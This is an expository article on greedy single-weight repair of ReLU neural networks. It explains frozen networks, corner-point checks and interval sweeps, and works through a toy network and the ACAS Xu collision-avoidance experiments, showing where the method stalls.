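# Greedy single-weight repair of neural networks: how the best one-weight change is found, and where the method stops

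## What it means to repair a trained network

Neural network repair means correcting a neural network after training. Someone finds inputs on which the network gives wrong outputs, then changes some of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, until those outputs are right. Training sets all the weights together from many examples, while repair starts from the trained weights and should change them only slightly. In 2019, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur of the University of California, Davis, proposed a repair procedure that changes one weight at a time. It finds the single-weight change that satisfies the most requirements, makes that change, and searches again. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure greedy because each step takes the largest immediate gain and ignores what later steps might need.

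Sotoudeh and Thakur, in *Correcting Deep Neural Networks with Small, Generalizing Patches*, worked with ACAS Xu, a network meant to keep aircraft from colliding. It takes five numbers that describe where another aircraft is and how both aircraft are moving, and it scores five advisories: strong left, weak left, weak right, strong right and clear of conflict. They plotted the advisories with their own plane at the centre and the other aircraft at every position around it. Most of the plot looked sensible, but the network advised a weak left, towards the other aircraft, in a stripe of positions behind the plane. They wanted to remove the stripe without changing the rest of the plot.

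### Layers, units and linear regions

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the result. The units between input and output are called hidden units. Greedy repair is for networks that use the ReLU activation function, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A hidden unit is on for a given input if its ReLU receives a positive number, and off otherwise.

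An input's activation pattern records which hidden units are on and which are off. For a fixed pattern, each ReLU either always copies its input or always outputs zero, so only multiplication by weights and addition remain, and the network computes an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The inputs that share a pattern make up a linear region. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that each region is a convex polyhedron, a body with flat faces and no dents, defined by one linear inequality per hidden unit. Here each pattern has its own region, though some authors would count two neighbouring regions as one if they have the same affine function.

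The number of regions may grow exponentially with the depth of the network, according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023). In practice, the number depends heavily on how much of the input space one looks at. Theoretical results suggest on the order of mⁿ regions for an n-dimensional piece of the input space and a network with m units. If we ignore constant factors, ACAS Xu, which has 300 hidden units, would have on the order of 90,000 regions in a two-dimensional slice and more than two trillion in the full five-dimensional space. This is why work on greedy repair uses slices.

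### A network small enough to do by hand

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, explain their later methods on a toy network, which will serve as the running example from here on. It has one input x, ranging from −1 to 2, one output N(x), and three hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(−x), h₂ = ReLU(x), h₃ = ReLU(x − 1).

For positive x the unit h₁ is off and the output is N(x) = h₃ − h₂.

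| x | h₂ | h₃ | N(x) = h₃ − h₂ | Units that are on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | h₂ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | h₂ |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | h₂, h₃ |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | h₂, h₃ |

Only h₁ is on to the left of 0. Between 0 and 1 only h₂ is on, so N(x) = −x and the output falls. Above 1 both h₂ and h₃ are on, so N(x) = (x − 1) − x = −1 and the output is constant. The linear regions are therefore the intervals [−1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, 2]. Neighbouring regions can share an endpoint because the output has no jump there. Three units could produce eight on/off patterns, but h₁ and h₂ are never on together, h₃ is never on without h₂, and all three are off only at x = 0.

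### Specifications

A repair needs a precise statement of what the network should do. In the 2019 definition a specification is a finite list of pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ), where each Xᵢ is a set of inputs and Yᵢ is the set of outputs allowed there. Both are convex polytopes, sets with flat faces such as a line segment, a polygon or a half-plane. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ. A repair is then a change δ to the weights such that

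f(x; θ + δ) ∈ Yᵢ for every x in Xᵢ and for every pair i.

If every Xᵢ is a single point, checking this condition means checking n outputs, but if some Xᵢ is a segment or a polygon, the condition covers infinitely many inputs. For instance, a picture of a handwritten digit is a point in 784-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel, and so is a foggy copy of it. Every point on the segment between them is the same digit with a different amount of fog. A single pair can take this segment as its Xᵢ and require the right label at every point on it.

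The toy network has one point specification and one region specification. The point specification requires −1 ≤ N(0.5) ≤ −0.8 and −0.2 ≤ N(1.5) ≤ 0. The network violates both conditions because N(0.5) = −0.5 is too high and N(1.5) = −1 is too low. The region specification requires −0.8 ≤ N(x) ≤ −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The network satisfies this up to x = 0.8 and violates it for every larger x in the interval, so testing only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would not reveal the fault. Both specifications define the allowed outputs by a list of linear inequalities, which Sotoudeh and Thakur write in general as Ay ≤ b. For the region specification, the inequalities are y ≤ −0.4 and −y ≤ 0.8.

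Labels fit the same form. A classifier has one output per label and chooses the label with the largest output, so "classify as A" means

yⱼ − y_A ≤ 0 for every other label j.

With five advisories, that makes four inequalities. They also hold when two outputs are exactly equal, so a further rule is needed to break ties. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) assigns ties to the label with the smallest index. *WARP* (2026), which presents a repair method for transformers, the networks behind current language models, instead requires the correct label to win by a positive margin.

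A linear program, the standard tool for solving many linear inequalities at once, cannot express an "either … or" rule, such as a safety property of ACAS Xu that permits either of two advisories. In their 2021 experiments, Sotoudeh and Thakur instead required, at each point they checked, whichever of the two permitted advisories already had the higher score. Any network that meets this stricter rule also meets the original one, but a repair might exist for the original rule even when none exists for the stricter one.

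A specification can protect behaviour as well as change it. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, the longer companion to the greedy paper, describe it as marking the regions where the classification should change and those where it should stay the same. It protects only the regions somebody has listed. In the greedy experiments these regions are two-dimensional, partly because finding all the linear regions soon becomes infeasible in higher dimensions and partly because a person can look at a plane and draw on it what the network should do. The specification places no constraints on the rest of the five-dimensional input space.

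### Why not simply train again

*PRUNE* (2025) divides repair methods into three families: retraining or fine-tuning, modification of selected weights, and the attachment of extra units to the faulty network. Greedy repair modifies selected weights. (Sotoudeh and Thakur called this "patching" in 2019, a word that *PRUNE* keeps for the attachment of extra units.)

Retraining means adding the inputs the network gets wrong, with their correct answers, to the original training data and training the network again from scratch. Sotoudeh and Thakur say that training SqueezeNet, an image-recognition network with 727,626 weights, takes days or weeks. The original data are often unavailable because they are private, belong to another company or have been lost. Retraining can also change the network in arbitrary ways and introduce new faults. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecture-Preserving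 Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that it does not guarantee correct answers even on the inputs that prompted it.

Fine-tuning takes less computation. It starts from the trained weights and continues training on only a small set of new examples. It uses gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The main danger is forgetting, where the network improves on the new examples but gets worse at things it did well before. This still happens in current systems. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning language models for particular tasks cut their scores on general capabilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. Those models were learning new skills rather than being repaired, so the figure illustrates the risk but does not measure it for repair.

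A failed fine-tuning run also does not show that no solution exists, because success depends on settings such as the learning rate (the size of each step). A rule that covers a whole region of inputs is harder still to enforce, since gradient descent works on finitely many points and can bring the error on all of them to zero while inputs in between still break the rule. One could search the region for violations, add them to the training set and fine-tune again, but Sotoudeh and Thakur note that this loop is slow and may never end.

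How much computation a special repair method saves over training depends on the network. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), fine-tuning repaired every network in a set of small networks in all five runs, using 0.6 seconds of computation per run. When training takes so little computation, the case for a special repair method depends on guarantees and side effects.

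### Four aims

In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur set out four requirements for a repair method, which Tao and colleagues restate using handwritten digits as an example. Suppose a network classifies a foggy 7 as a 5.

- **Meeting the specification.** The repaired network must read that 7 correctly, and likewise every other input the specification covers.
- **Generalization.** The repair should also help with similar inputs that nobody listed, such as a foggy 9 that the network reads as an 8.
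- **Low drawdown.** A clear 2 that the network read correctly before the repair should still come out as a 2. Drawdown is the loss of such correct behaviour.
- **Speed.** The method should finish in reasonable time on networks of realistic size.

A proof can show whether a network meets its specification, but generalization and drawdown must be measured on test sets that do not overlap with the specification. Let N be the original network and N′ the repaired one. Generalization is accuracy(N′, G) − accuracy(N, G), where G is a set of inputs similar to the repaired ones. Drawdown is accuracy(N, D) − accuracy(N′, D), where D is a set of inputs that are unlike the repaired ones and represent what the network had already learned. If accuracy on D falls from 96% to 94%, drawdown is 2 percentage points. If accuracy on D rises, drawdown is negative.

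The aims conflict. A lookup table placed in front of the network, with the right answer for each listed input, would meet a point specification and cause no drawdown, but it would not generalize to any other input. Drawdown is also a rather lenient measure, because a repair can change many answers and still score zero, for example by breaking ten correct answers in D and fixing ten wrong ones. In 2021 Sotoudeh and Thakur stated the aim more strictly as locality, which requires the repaired network to behave as the original did on inputs unlike those being repaired.

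### Why few weights, and small changes

For ACAS Xu, someone draws the specification on a two-dimensional slice and hopes that the repair will work in all five dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur worried that the repair might overfit, correcting the slice but leaving the same fault at other speeds, or might introduce unexpected behaviour at those speeds. To avoid both, they kept the repair small, in the number of weights it changes and in the size of each change. The method therefore changes one weight per step and, among equally good changes to that weight, chooses the smallest. The calculation relies on a special two-copy form of the network, called the frozen network.

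It is plausible that limiting a repair to a few weights helps it address the actual fault. A network with 13,000 weights can satisfy a list of requirements in a great many ways, most of which have little to do with the fault, and a method limited to a handful of weights has less room for contrived solutions. Small repairs are also attractive in safety-critical uses. One certification question Wurm raises is whether a network that failed can be patched without invalidating the rest of its safety case, and a change to five weights at least looks easier to defend than a change to all of them.

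It is still a hypothesis, because the method limits how much the weights change, while the concern is how much the outputs change. In the toy network, raising the weight between h₃ and the output from 1 to 1.1 has no effect for x up to 1, where h₃ is off. The output rises by 0.05 at x = 1.5 and by 0.1 at x = 2, and it would rise by 1 at x = 11 if the input could go that far. The same small weight change therefore has no effect in some linear regions and an effect that grows with x in another. In a classifier, even a tiny change in the outputs can flip the label where two scores are nearly equal.

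The 2021 method comes with a proof that its repair is the smallest possible within one layer of the frozen network, and Sotoudeh and Thakur expect such a repair to preserve existing behaviour. The proof covers only the size of the weight change. No theorem shows that small changes also correct the same fault on other inputs and leave everything else intact. This is an empirical claim, and one can test it only on inputs outside the specification.

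## How the best change to one weight is computed

One could pass the repair condition, that f(x; θ + δ) lies in Yᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, directly to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetical conditions. Sotoudeh and Thakur consider this infeasible even for a leading solver such as Z3, because the condition is so far from linear. They name three sources of non-linearity:

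- The network function bends wherever a ReLU switches on or off, and the number of on/off combinations can be exponential.
- The condition must hold at infinitely many inputs x while δ is still unknown.
- If δ changes weights in several layers, the changes multiply one another.

Freezing the network fixes which units are on, which removes the bends. A theorem about corners then reduces the infinitely many inputs to a finite list. Changing only one weight at a time avoids products of unknowns and leaves a problem with one unknown number, which a computer can solve exactly by sorting.

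### Fixing which units are on

In an ordinary ReLU network, a weight before a ReLU affects both which inputs turn the unit on and what value the unit passes on. Suppose we double the weight from x to h₃ in the toy network, from 1 to 2. Then h₃ = ReLU(2x − 1), so the output has a different slope where h₃ is on. But h₃ also switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1, so the linear regions become [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 2].

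Because of this double role, the output is not linear in the weight, even at a single input. At x = 0.75, the output stays at −0.75 as the weight rises from 1 to 4/3, because h₃ is still off. Above 4/3, h₃ is on and the output rises with the weight. A solver has to treat these two cases separately, and in a deep network one early weight can switch many later units on or off.

The frozen network gives each job its own copy of the weights, the activation weights θᵃ and the value weights θᵛ. The input x enters both copies. Each hidden unit then receives two numbers, zᵃ from the activation copy and zᵛ from the value copy, and its modified ReLU outputs

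(zᵃ, zᵛ) if zᵃ > 0, and (0, 0) if zᵃ ≤ 0.

The activation number alone determines whether the unit is on. At the end, the network returns only the numbers from the value copy. Nothing passes from the value copy to the activation copy, so changing a value weight cannot switch a unit on or off.

Before the repair, the two copies are identical, so zᵃ and zᵛ always agree and the frozen version of any ReLU network computes exactly what the original did. After a change to θᵛ, zᵃ and zᵛ can differ, and a unit can output a negative number, which an ordinary ReLU never does. For example, if zᵃ = 1 and zᵛ = −1, the value output is −1.

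Repairing only value weights changes the affine functions inside the linear regions but leaves the regions where they were. On the ACAS Xu plot, such a repair can move the boundary between two advisories within a region, but not the region's edges.

Changing the weight from 1 to 2 only in the value copy of the toy network has no effect at x = 0.75. The unit h₃ stays off there and the output stays at −0.75, as they would for any new weight. At x = 1.5 the unit is on, its value is 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2, and the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. But the output now jumps at x = 1, from −1 at that point to 0 immediately to its right. An ordinary ReLU network has no jumps, but a frozen network can have them at the borders between regions once its two copies differ.

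The repaired network must also keep both copies, since the guarantees do not hold for an ordinary network with the same changed weight. In the worst case, this doubles the computation for each input. But when the copies differ in only a few weights, a program can run one copy and track the differences. Sotoudeh and Thakur calculate that changing one weight in the layer just before the last ReLU adds one multiplication and one addition, and that a change in the final layer adds no computation.

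### Checking corners instead of whole regions

Suppose the specification requires f(x) ∈ Y for every x in a bounded polytope X. The linear regions of the network cut X into pieces P₁, …, Pₘ. On each piece Pᵢ, the frozen network computes one affine function Fᵢ. Changing the value weights may change Fᵢ, but it stays affine on Pᵢ. By Theorem 2 of the greedy paper, the network satisfies the specification on all of X if and only if Fᵢ(v) ∈ Y for every corner v of every piece Pᵢ, so only finitely many checks are needed.

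The proof uses only convexity. Let x be any point of a piece P with corners v₁, …, vₖ. Because P is a bounded convex polytope, x is a weighted average of its corners:

x = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, where no λ is negative and the λs add up to 1.

An affine function preserves weighted averages, so

F(x) = λ₁F(v₁) + … + λₖF(vₖ).

If every F(vⱼ) lies in Y, then F(x) is a weighted average of points in Y, so it lies in Y because Y is convex. Conversely, suppose the requirement holds on all of X. Each corner v has points inside P arbitrarily close to it, and F is continuous, so F(v) is a limit of points in Y. Y includes its boundary, so F(v) lies in Y.

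Sotoudeh and Thakur call these corners key points. In the toy network, the border at x = 1 cuts the interval [0.5, 1.5] into the pieces [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5], so the key points are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5. The point 1 appears twice because it is a corner of both pieces, and each piece has its own affine function.

This double entry matters because of the jumps. The condition in the greedy paper uses f(v), the network's output at the corner, which is one value per point. Sotoudeh and Thakur's longer companion paper uses Fᵢ(v), the value of each piece's own affine function there, and the proof needs this second form.

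For example, suppose earlier steps have added −0.6 to the value weight from x to h₃ and 0.9 to the bias of h₃. The output is now −0.6x − 0.1 to the right of 1, but at x = 1 itself h₃ is off and the output is −1. Take the requirement −1.1 ≤ N(x) ≤ −0.9 on [1, 1.5]. The output is −1 at both ends, so both pass, but just to the right of 1 it is about −0.7, which breaks the requirement. This violation is found by evaluating the right-hand piece's own function at 1, which gives −0.7. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Sotoudeh and Thakur give the matching rule for derivatives, which is to use the activation pattern from the interior of the piece when computing its derivative at a corner.

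The argument also needs piecewise-linear activation functions. With a curved function such as tanh, the network is not affine on any piece, so correct outputs at the corners would not guarantee correct outputs between them.

### Why the regions are two-dimensional

To list the key points, one must first find the linear regions. The algorithm of Sotoudeh and Thakur starts with a polygon in the chosen slice of the input space and stores it as a list of corners in counter-clockwise order. It then goes through the network layer by layer:

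1. For each hidden unit in the layer, compute the number that its ReLU receives at every corner of the polygon.
2. If a unit receives no numbers of opposite sign, it needs no cut, because it is on throughout the inside of the polygon or off throughout it.
3. If the signs differ, find the two places on the polygon's edge where the number is zero, and cut the polygon in two along the line between them.
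4. Treat each of the new polygons in the same way until no unit in the layer requires a cut, then apply the layer and go on to the next.

Suppose the unit's input is s at one end of an edge and s′ at the other, with opposite signs. The cut goes where the input is zero, which is a fraction s/(s − s′) of the way from the first end to the second. For example, if s = 2 and s′ = −1, the cut is two thirds of the way along.

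The method works well because polygons, stored as lists of corners, are easy both to cut and to push through a layer. In higher dimensions, a corner list still makes it easy to push a polytope through a layer, but cutting the polytope is generally hard. A polytope can also be stored as a list of inequalities. Cutting it then only adds one inequality, but pushing it through a layer is harder, and rounding errors can build up from layer to layer.

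For ACAS Xu, Sotoudeh and Thakur computed the regions in eight two-dimensional slices. Each slice took 10 to 13 seconds and contained between 30,769 and 38,965 regions, well below the rough estimate of 90,000 given earlier. Regions are easier to find along a line segment than in a polygon. By 2021, they could quickly find the regions along a segment even for large networks, while polygons were practical for medium-sized ones.

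The proof of Theorem 2 holds in any dimension, so the only limits are the number of regions and the work of finding them. *AffineLens* (2026) gives a method for enumerating the regions of a bounded input polytope of any dimension, and measures the computation by the linear programs it has to solve. Even with such a method, greedy repair would need every corner of every region. A region in five dimensions has at least six corners, and the rough estimate for the full input space of ACAS Xu was more than two trillion regions.

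A specification can combine several two-dimensional slices because their key points go into one list. In the companion paper, Sotoudeh and Thakur say there are "often well over 30,000" key points, and they give this as the main reason for changing only one weight at a time.

### What one weight does to the output

Take one key point v and the piece it belongs to. Within that piece each ReLU multiplies its input by a fixed number, 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Let D₁, D₂, … be the matrices that hold these ones and zeros on their diagonals, and let M₁, …, M_L be the matrices of value weights. (To include the biases, add a constant 1 to the numbers entering each layer.) The output is then a product of matrices:

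F(v) = M_L D_{L−1} M_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ M₁ v.

Now choose one weight w, in row r and column c of the matrix Mⱼ. Write A for the product of all the matrices to the left of Mⱼ, and b for the vector obtained by applying everything to its right to v. The output is A Mⱼ b. Adding δ to w adds δ·b_c to entry r of the vector Mⱼb and leaves the other entries alone. Multiplying by A then gives

new output = F(v) + δ · b_c · (column r of A).

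The weight w occurs in neither A nor b. The ones and zeros do not depend on it either, because the activation copy sets them. The factor that multiplies δ is therefore a constant, and it equals the derivative of the output with respect to w. This is Theorem 1:

f(v; θᵃ, θᵛ + δ) = F(v) + δ · ∂f/∂w.

Here the derivative exactly predicts the effect of a change δ of any size, whereas a derivative is usually accurate only for very small changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove the theorem by noting that all higher derivatives are zero, so the first-order Taylor expansion is exact.

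The factor is the number that the weight multiplies, times the effect of the receiving unit on the output. For the weight from x to h₂ in the toy network, that number is x and the effect of h₂ on the output is −1, so the derivative is −x. If this weight changes by δ, the output at x = 1.5 becomes −1 − 1.5δ.

With changes in two layers the formula fails. Change the weight from x to h₂ by α and the weight from h₂ to the output by β. For x between 0 and 1, the output becomes

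(−1 + β)(1 + α)x = −x − αx + βx + αβx,

and the last term contains a product of the two unknowns. Changes to several weights in the same layer produce no such products, only linear inequalities with many unknowns. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this in 2019 with Z3 and found it very slow, especially in view of how well changes to one or a few weights worked.

Theorem 1 applies only to weights that the network uses in one place. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, slides a small filter across the picture, so each filter weight appears in many entries of the layer's matrix. Let S be a matrix with a 1 in each of those entries and 0 elsewhere. The new output is F(v) + δ·A S b, which is still affine in δ. The restriction is therefore stricter than necessary for convolutional layers, as long as all the copies of the weight are in one layer. A more general theorem by Sotoudeh and Thakur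 (2021) covers this case, because it shows that the output is linear in all the value weights of a layer together. If a network uses the same weight in two successive layers, a change to it can produce a δ² term, and the method no longer applies directly.

### Turning constraints into intervals

Each key point comes with a set Y of allowed outputs, defined by linear inequalities. Write one of them as a·y ≤ β, and write g for the derivative ∂f/∂w at the key point. By Theorem 1, the inequality holds after the change if

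(a·g) δ ≤ β − a·F(v).

δ is the only unknown in this inequality. Dividing by a·g gives an upper limit for δ if a·g is positive and a lower limit if it is negative. If a·g is zero, the weight does not affect the inequality, which holds either for every δ or for none.

All the inequalities at a key point must hold at the same time, so the acceptable values of δ form an interval. This interval may be a single value, unbounded in one or both directions, or empty. It contains 0 exactly when the key point is already correct.

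Take the toy network's region specification, −0.8 ≤ N(x) ≤ −0.4 on [0.5, 1.5]. If the weight from x to h₂ changes by δ, the four key points give these intervals:

| Key point | Piece | Output after the change | Acceptable δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [0.5, 1] | −0.5 − 0.5δ | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | −1 − δ | −0.6 to −0.2 |
| 1 | [1, 1.5] | −1 − δ | −0.6 to −0.2 |
| 1.5 | [1, 1.5] | −1 − 1.5δ | −0.4 to about −0.133 |

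If every constraint must hold, this is a linear program with one variable. Any δ from the largest lower limit to the smallest upper limit is a full repair. If the largest lower limit exceeds the smallest upper limit, no change to this weight can fully repair the network. Here both limits are −0.2, so δ = −0.2 is the only solution.

The value weight from x to h₂ therefore falls from 1 to 0.8. The output becomes −0.8x between 0 and 1, and (x − 1) − 0.8x = 0.2x − 1 between 1 and 2. It is −0.4 at x = 0.5, −0.8 at x = 1 and −0.7 at x = 1.5. The output is at the upper limit at x = 0.5 and the lower limit at x = 1, so no other δ satisfies both. By Theorem 2, all the inputs in between also satisfy the specification, so changing one weight has repaired the whole region.

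Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) find the same repair with a linear program that can change all the first-layer weights at once and minimizes the total change. The solution changes this one weight by −0.2 and leaves the others unchanged.

### When the intervals do not all overlap

Usually no change to a single weight satisfies every constraint, so the task is to find a δ that lies in as many of the intervals as possible. Satisfying as many conditions as possible is generally a hard problem, but it is easy here because each condition is an interval on a line.

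The weight from x to h₃, for example, has no effect to the left of 1, so for every δ the key point 0.5 stays correct and the left-hand entry for the point 1 stays wrong. The right-hand entry for 1 requires δ between 0.2 and 0.6, and the key point 1.5 requires δ between about 0.133 and 0.4. At most three of the four constraints can hold.

A sweep finds the best δ by moving along the number line from left to right and counting the intervals that contain the current position. The count goes up by one where an interval begins and down by one after an interval ends. For this weight the count starts at 1, because every δ is acceptable for the key point 0.5. It rises to 2 at 0.133 and to 3 at 0.2, falls to 2 after 0.4 and returns to 1 after 0.6. The best values of δ therefore run from 0.2 to 0.4, and the method chooses 0.2, the one closest to zero.

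Where one interval begins and another ends, the sweep must add the new interval before removing the old one. For the weight from x to h₂, the interval of the key point 0.5 begins at −0.2, where the two intervals of the point 1 end. A sweep that removed those two first would never count more than three and would miss the only full repair. Rounding can cause the same error if it moves one of the endpoints.

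With n constraints there are at most 2n endpoints. Sorting them takes O(n log n) time, which grows slightly faster than n, and the sweep takes time proportional to n. Sotoudeh and Thakur state in Theorem 3 that, for any one weight, the smallest change that satisfies as many constraints as possible can be found in O(n log n) time.

To complete a single-weight step, the method repeats this calculation for every weight under consideration and compares the results. For the toy network, the comparison is as follows:

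| Value weight | Most constraints satisfied, out of 4 | Smallest such δ |
|---|---|---|
| x to h₁, or h₁ to output | 1 | 0 |
| x to h₂ | 4 | −0.2 |
| x to h₃ | 3 | 0.2 |
| bias of h₃ | 3 | 0.2 |
| h₂ to output | 4 | 0.2 |
| h₃ to output | 2 | 0.4 |

The weights into and out of h₁ have no influence because h₁ is off throughout the region. The single weight into h₂ and the single weight out of it tie for first place, with changes of equal size. The choice between them makes no difference here, since reducing either by a fifth produces the same output. In a larger network, two tied weights could behave quite differently outside the specification, and Theorem 3 does not determine which to choose.

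The count gives every key point the same importance. A part of the plot with many small linear regions has many corners, so it has more influence on the result than an equally large part with few regions. The count also does not distinguish between correcting a fault and protecting behaviour that was already right, so a step may break ten constraints that held before if it satisfies eleven others.

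### The step and the loop

In pseudocode, with n as the number of key points, the whole method looks like this:

```
SINGLE-WEIGHT STEP
    best count = number of constraints that hold now
    best change = none
    for each value weight w under consideration:
        for each key point v, with its piece P:
            F = output at v, using the activation pattern of P
            g = derivative of that output with respect to w
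            interval = all δ for which F + δ·g is allowed at v
        sort the ends of the n intervals and sweep
        count = the greatest number of overlapping intervals
        δ = the value closest to zero that reaches this count
        if count > best count,
           or count = best count and |δ| is smaller than
           the size of the best change so far (0 if none):
               best count = count
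               best change = (w, δ)
    return best count and best change

GREEDY REPAIR
    copy the trained weights into θᵃ and θᵛ
    find the linear regions inside every Xᵢ
    list their corners as key points, once for each piece
    repeat:
        run SINGLE-WEIGHT STEP
        if the count has not risen, stop
        add δ to the value weight w
```

The program finds the regions and key points only once, because θᵃ never changes, but it must recompute the outputs and derivatives after each step. In the toy network, for instance, the derivative with respect to the weight from h₂ to the output was x before the repair and is 0.8x after it.

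The loop can always leave every weight unchanged, so the number of satisfied constraints never falls. Each accepted step raises that number by at least one, so with n constraints the loop ends after at most n accepted steps, though some constraints may still fail.

For W weights, the sorting and sweeping in one step take O(W n log n) time. Backpropagation gives the derivatives of one output with respect to all the weights in a single backward pass, so each key point needs one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each output.

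For ACAS Xu, with 13,000 weights and 30,000 key points, a step over the whole network would still involve 390 million intervals. Sotoudeh and Thakur searched only one layer in each of their experiments. For two of the three specifications, they searched the layer before the last ReLU, whose 2,500 weights would need 75 million intervals with the same number of key points. For the third, they searched the final layer, whose 250 weights would need 7.5 million. Searching one layer avoids most of the computation, but it finds only the best change in that layer, and changing a weight in another layer might have satisfied more constraints.

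## Why greedy repair can stop before the network is fixed

Greedy repair always ends, but it may leave some constraints unmet. Sotoudeh and Thakur do not promise a full repair in either the greedy paper or their longer companion paper.

The loop may stop early because no full repair exists. In the toy network, for example, only h₃ has a bias, and h₃ is off at input 0, so N(0) is 0 for every choice of value weights. No repair can meet a specification that requires N(0) ≤ −0.5. A repair may also exist only in a layer that the search left out, or greedy repair may miss one among the weights it searched. The loop ends the same way in all three cases, so the stop alone does not show whether a better repair exists.

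The ACAS Xu experiments do not establish how often this happens. After five weight changes, between 97.0% and 99.994% of the constraints held, depending on the specification. All three runs ended after exactly five changes, which suggests a fixed limit, so they probably do not show where greedy repair would have stopped without one.

### A dead end in the toy network

The toy network's point specification requires −1 ≤ N(0.5) ≤ −0.8 and −0.2 ≤ N(1.5) ≤ 0. The unrepaired network violates both constraints. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) use this specification to explain layer repair but do not run greedy repair on it. The greedy steps below are a hand calculation based on their formulas.

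Let only the first-layer value weights change. Write Δ₂ for the change to the weight from x to h₂, Δ₃ for the change to the weight from x to h₃, and Δ₄ for the change to the bias of h₃. The outputs become

N(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂,

N(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

If only one of these numbers differs from zero, the acceptable values are:

| Value weight | Changes that correct N(0.5) | Changes that correct N(1.5) | Smallest change that corrects either |
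|---|---|---|---|
| x to h₁ | none | none | none |
| x to h₂ | 0.6 to 1 | −2/3 to −8/15 | −8/15 |
| x to h₃ | none | 8/15 to 2/3 | 8/15 |
| bias of h₃ | none | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 |

No row has a value that corrects both outputs, so the best single-weight step satisfies only one of the two constraints. The smallest such step has size 8/15 (about 0.533), and the method can take it by either lowering the weight into h₂ or raising the weight into h₃.

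The loop stops after either first step. N(0.5) depends only on Δ₂, which must end up between 0.6 and 1. If the first step lowered the weight into h₂, raising Δ₂ to at least 0.6 lowers N(1.5) to −1.9 or less, which satisfies one constraint but violates the other. If the first step raised the weight into h₃, then raising the weight into h₂ by 0.6 moves N(1.5) from −0.2 to −1.1, so again only one constraint holds. Changes to h₃ alone don't affect N(0.5). The count therefore stays at 1.

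Yet two single-weight steps can repair the network:

| Changes so far | N(0.5) | N(1.5) | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Δ₂ = −8/15 | about −0.233 | −0.2 | 1, dead end |
| Δ₃ = 8/15 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1, dead end |
| Δ₂ = 0.6 | −0.8 | −1.9 | 1 |
| Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 17/15 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 2 |

The count rises at both steps of the successful route, from 0 to 1 and then to 2. Greedy repair would accept either step, but it never takes the first because 0.6 is larger than 8/15. The successful route ends at the repair with the smallest total change in that layer, which Sotoudeh and Thakur's linear program finds directly.

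Searching the output weights as well would not help. The output weights of h₂ and h₃ each scale only one unit's contribution, just as the weights into those units do, and the repair needs both contributions to grow.

### What the count leaves out

The count does not change when a failing output moves closer to its allowed range but stays outside it. At x = 0.5, outputs of −0.79, −0.5 and −0.233 all count equally as failures. When the first step lowers the weight into h₂, it pushes N(0.5) further from its allowed range, and the count does not reflect this.

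A step also cannot change two weights at once. Suppose the method has raised the weight into h₃ by 8/15. Raising the weights into h₂ and h₃ by 0.6 each would then finish the repair, because N(0.5) would fall to −0.8 and the two changes would cancel at x = 1.5. But raising only the weight into h₂ makes N(1.5) too low, and raising only the weight into h₃ makes it too high.

The same limit can stop greedy repair before its first step. For example, a network might have two outputs that must both be at least 0 at a key point but are both −1 there. Each final-layer weight affects only one output, so if the search covers only the final layer, every single-weight change leaves at least one output at −1. The key point still fails, and the loop ends with nothing changed. Counting the two inequalities separately would avoid this stall, because correcting one output would raise the count. It would not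 help with the toy specification, where two of the four inequalities hold at the start, three hold after the first greedy step, and no single-weight step from there satisfies all four.

Finally, the method prefers the smallest change regardless of what later steps will need. Here that preference decides the outcome, although the two changes differ in size by only 1/15 (8/15 against 0.6). Sotoudeh and Thakur prefer small changes to preserve behaviour outside the specification, so reversing the preference would work against that aim.

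### Sideways moves, restarts and pairs

One remedy is to accept sideways moves, which leave the count unchanged. Tiny changes that accomplish nothing do this too, so a reasonable rule is to accept a sideways move only if it satisfies at least one constraint that failed before.

With this rule, the repair escapes both dead ends in the toy network. If the first step raised the weight into h₃, the only useful sideways move raises the weight into h₂ by 0.6, which corrects N(0.5) but makes N(1.5) wrong. The next step raises the weight into h₃ by another 0.6 and satisfies both constraints. If the first step lowered the weight into h₂, the sideways move raises that weight by 17/15, and the next step raises the weight into h₃ by 17/15. Both routes end at the same repair after three steps.

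Allowing sideways moves removes the guarantee that the loop ends. If only the weight into h₂ could change, sideways moves would switch it between −8/15 and 0.6 forever, each time correcting one output and spoiling the other. A program can prevent this by never returning to a set of satisfied constraints that it has already visited. But n constraints have 2ⁿ possible sets, so in practice it would also need a limit on the number of steps.

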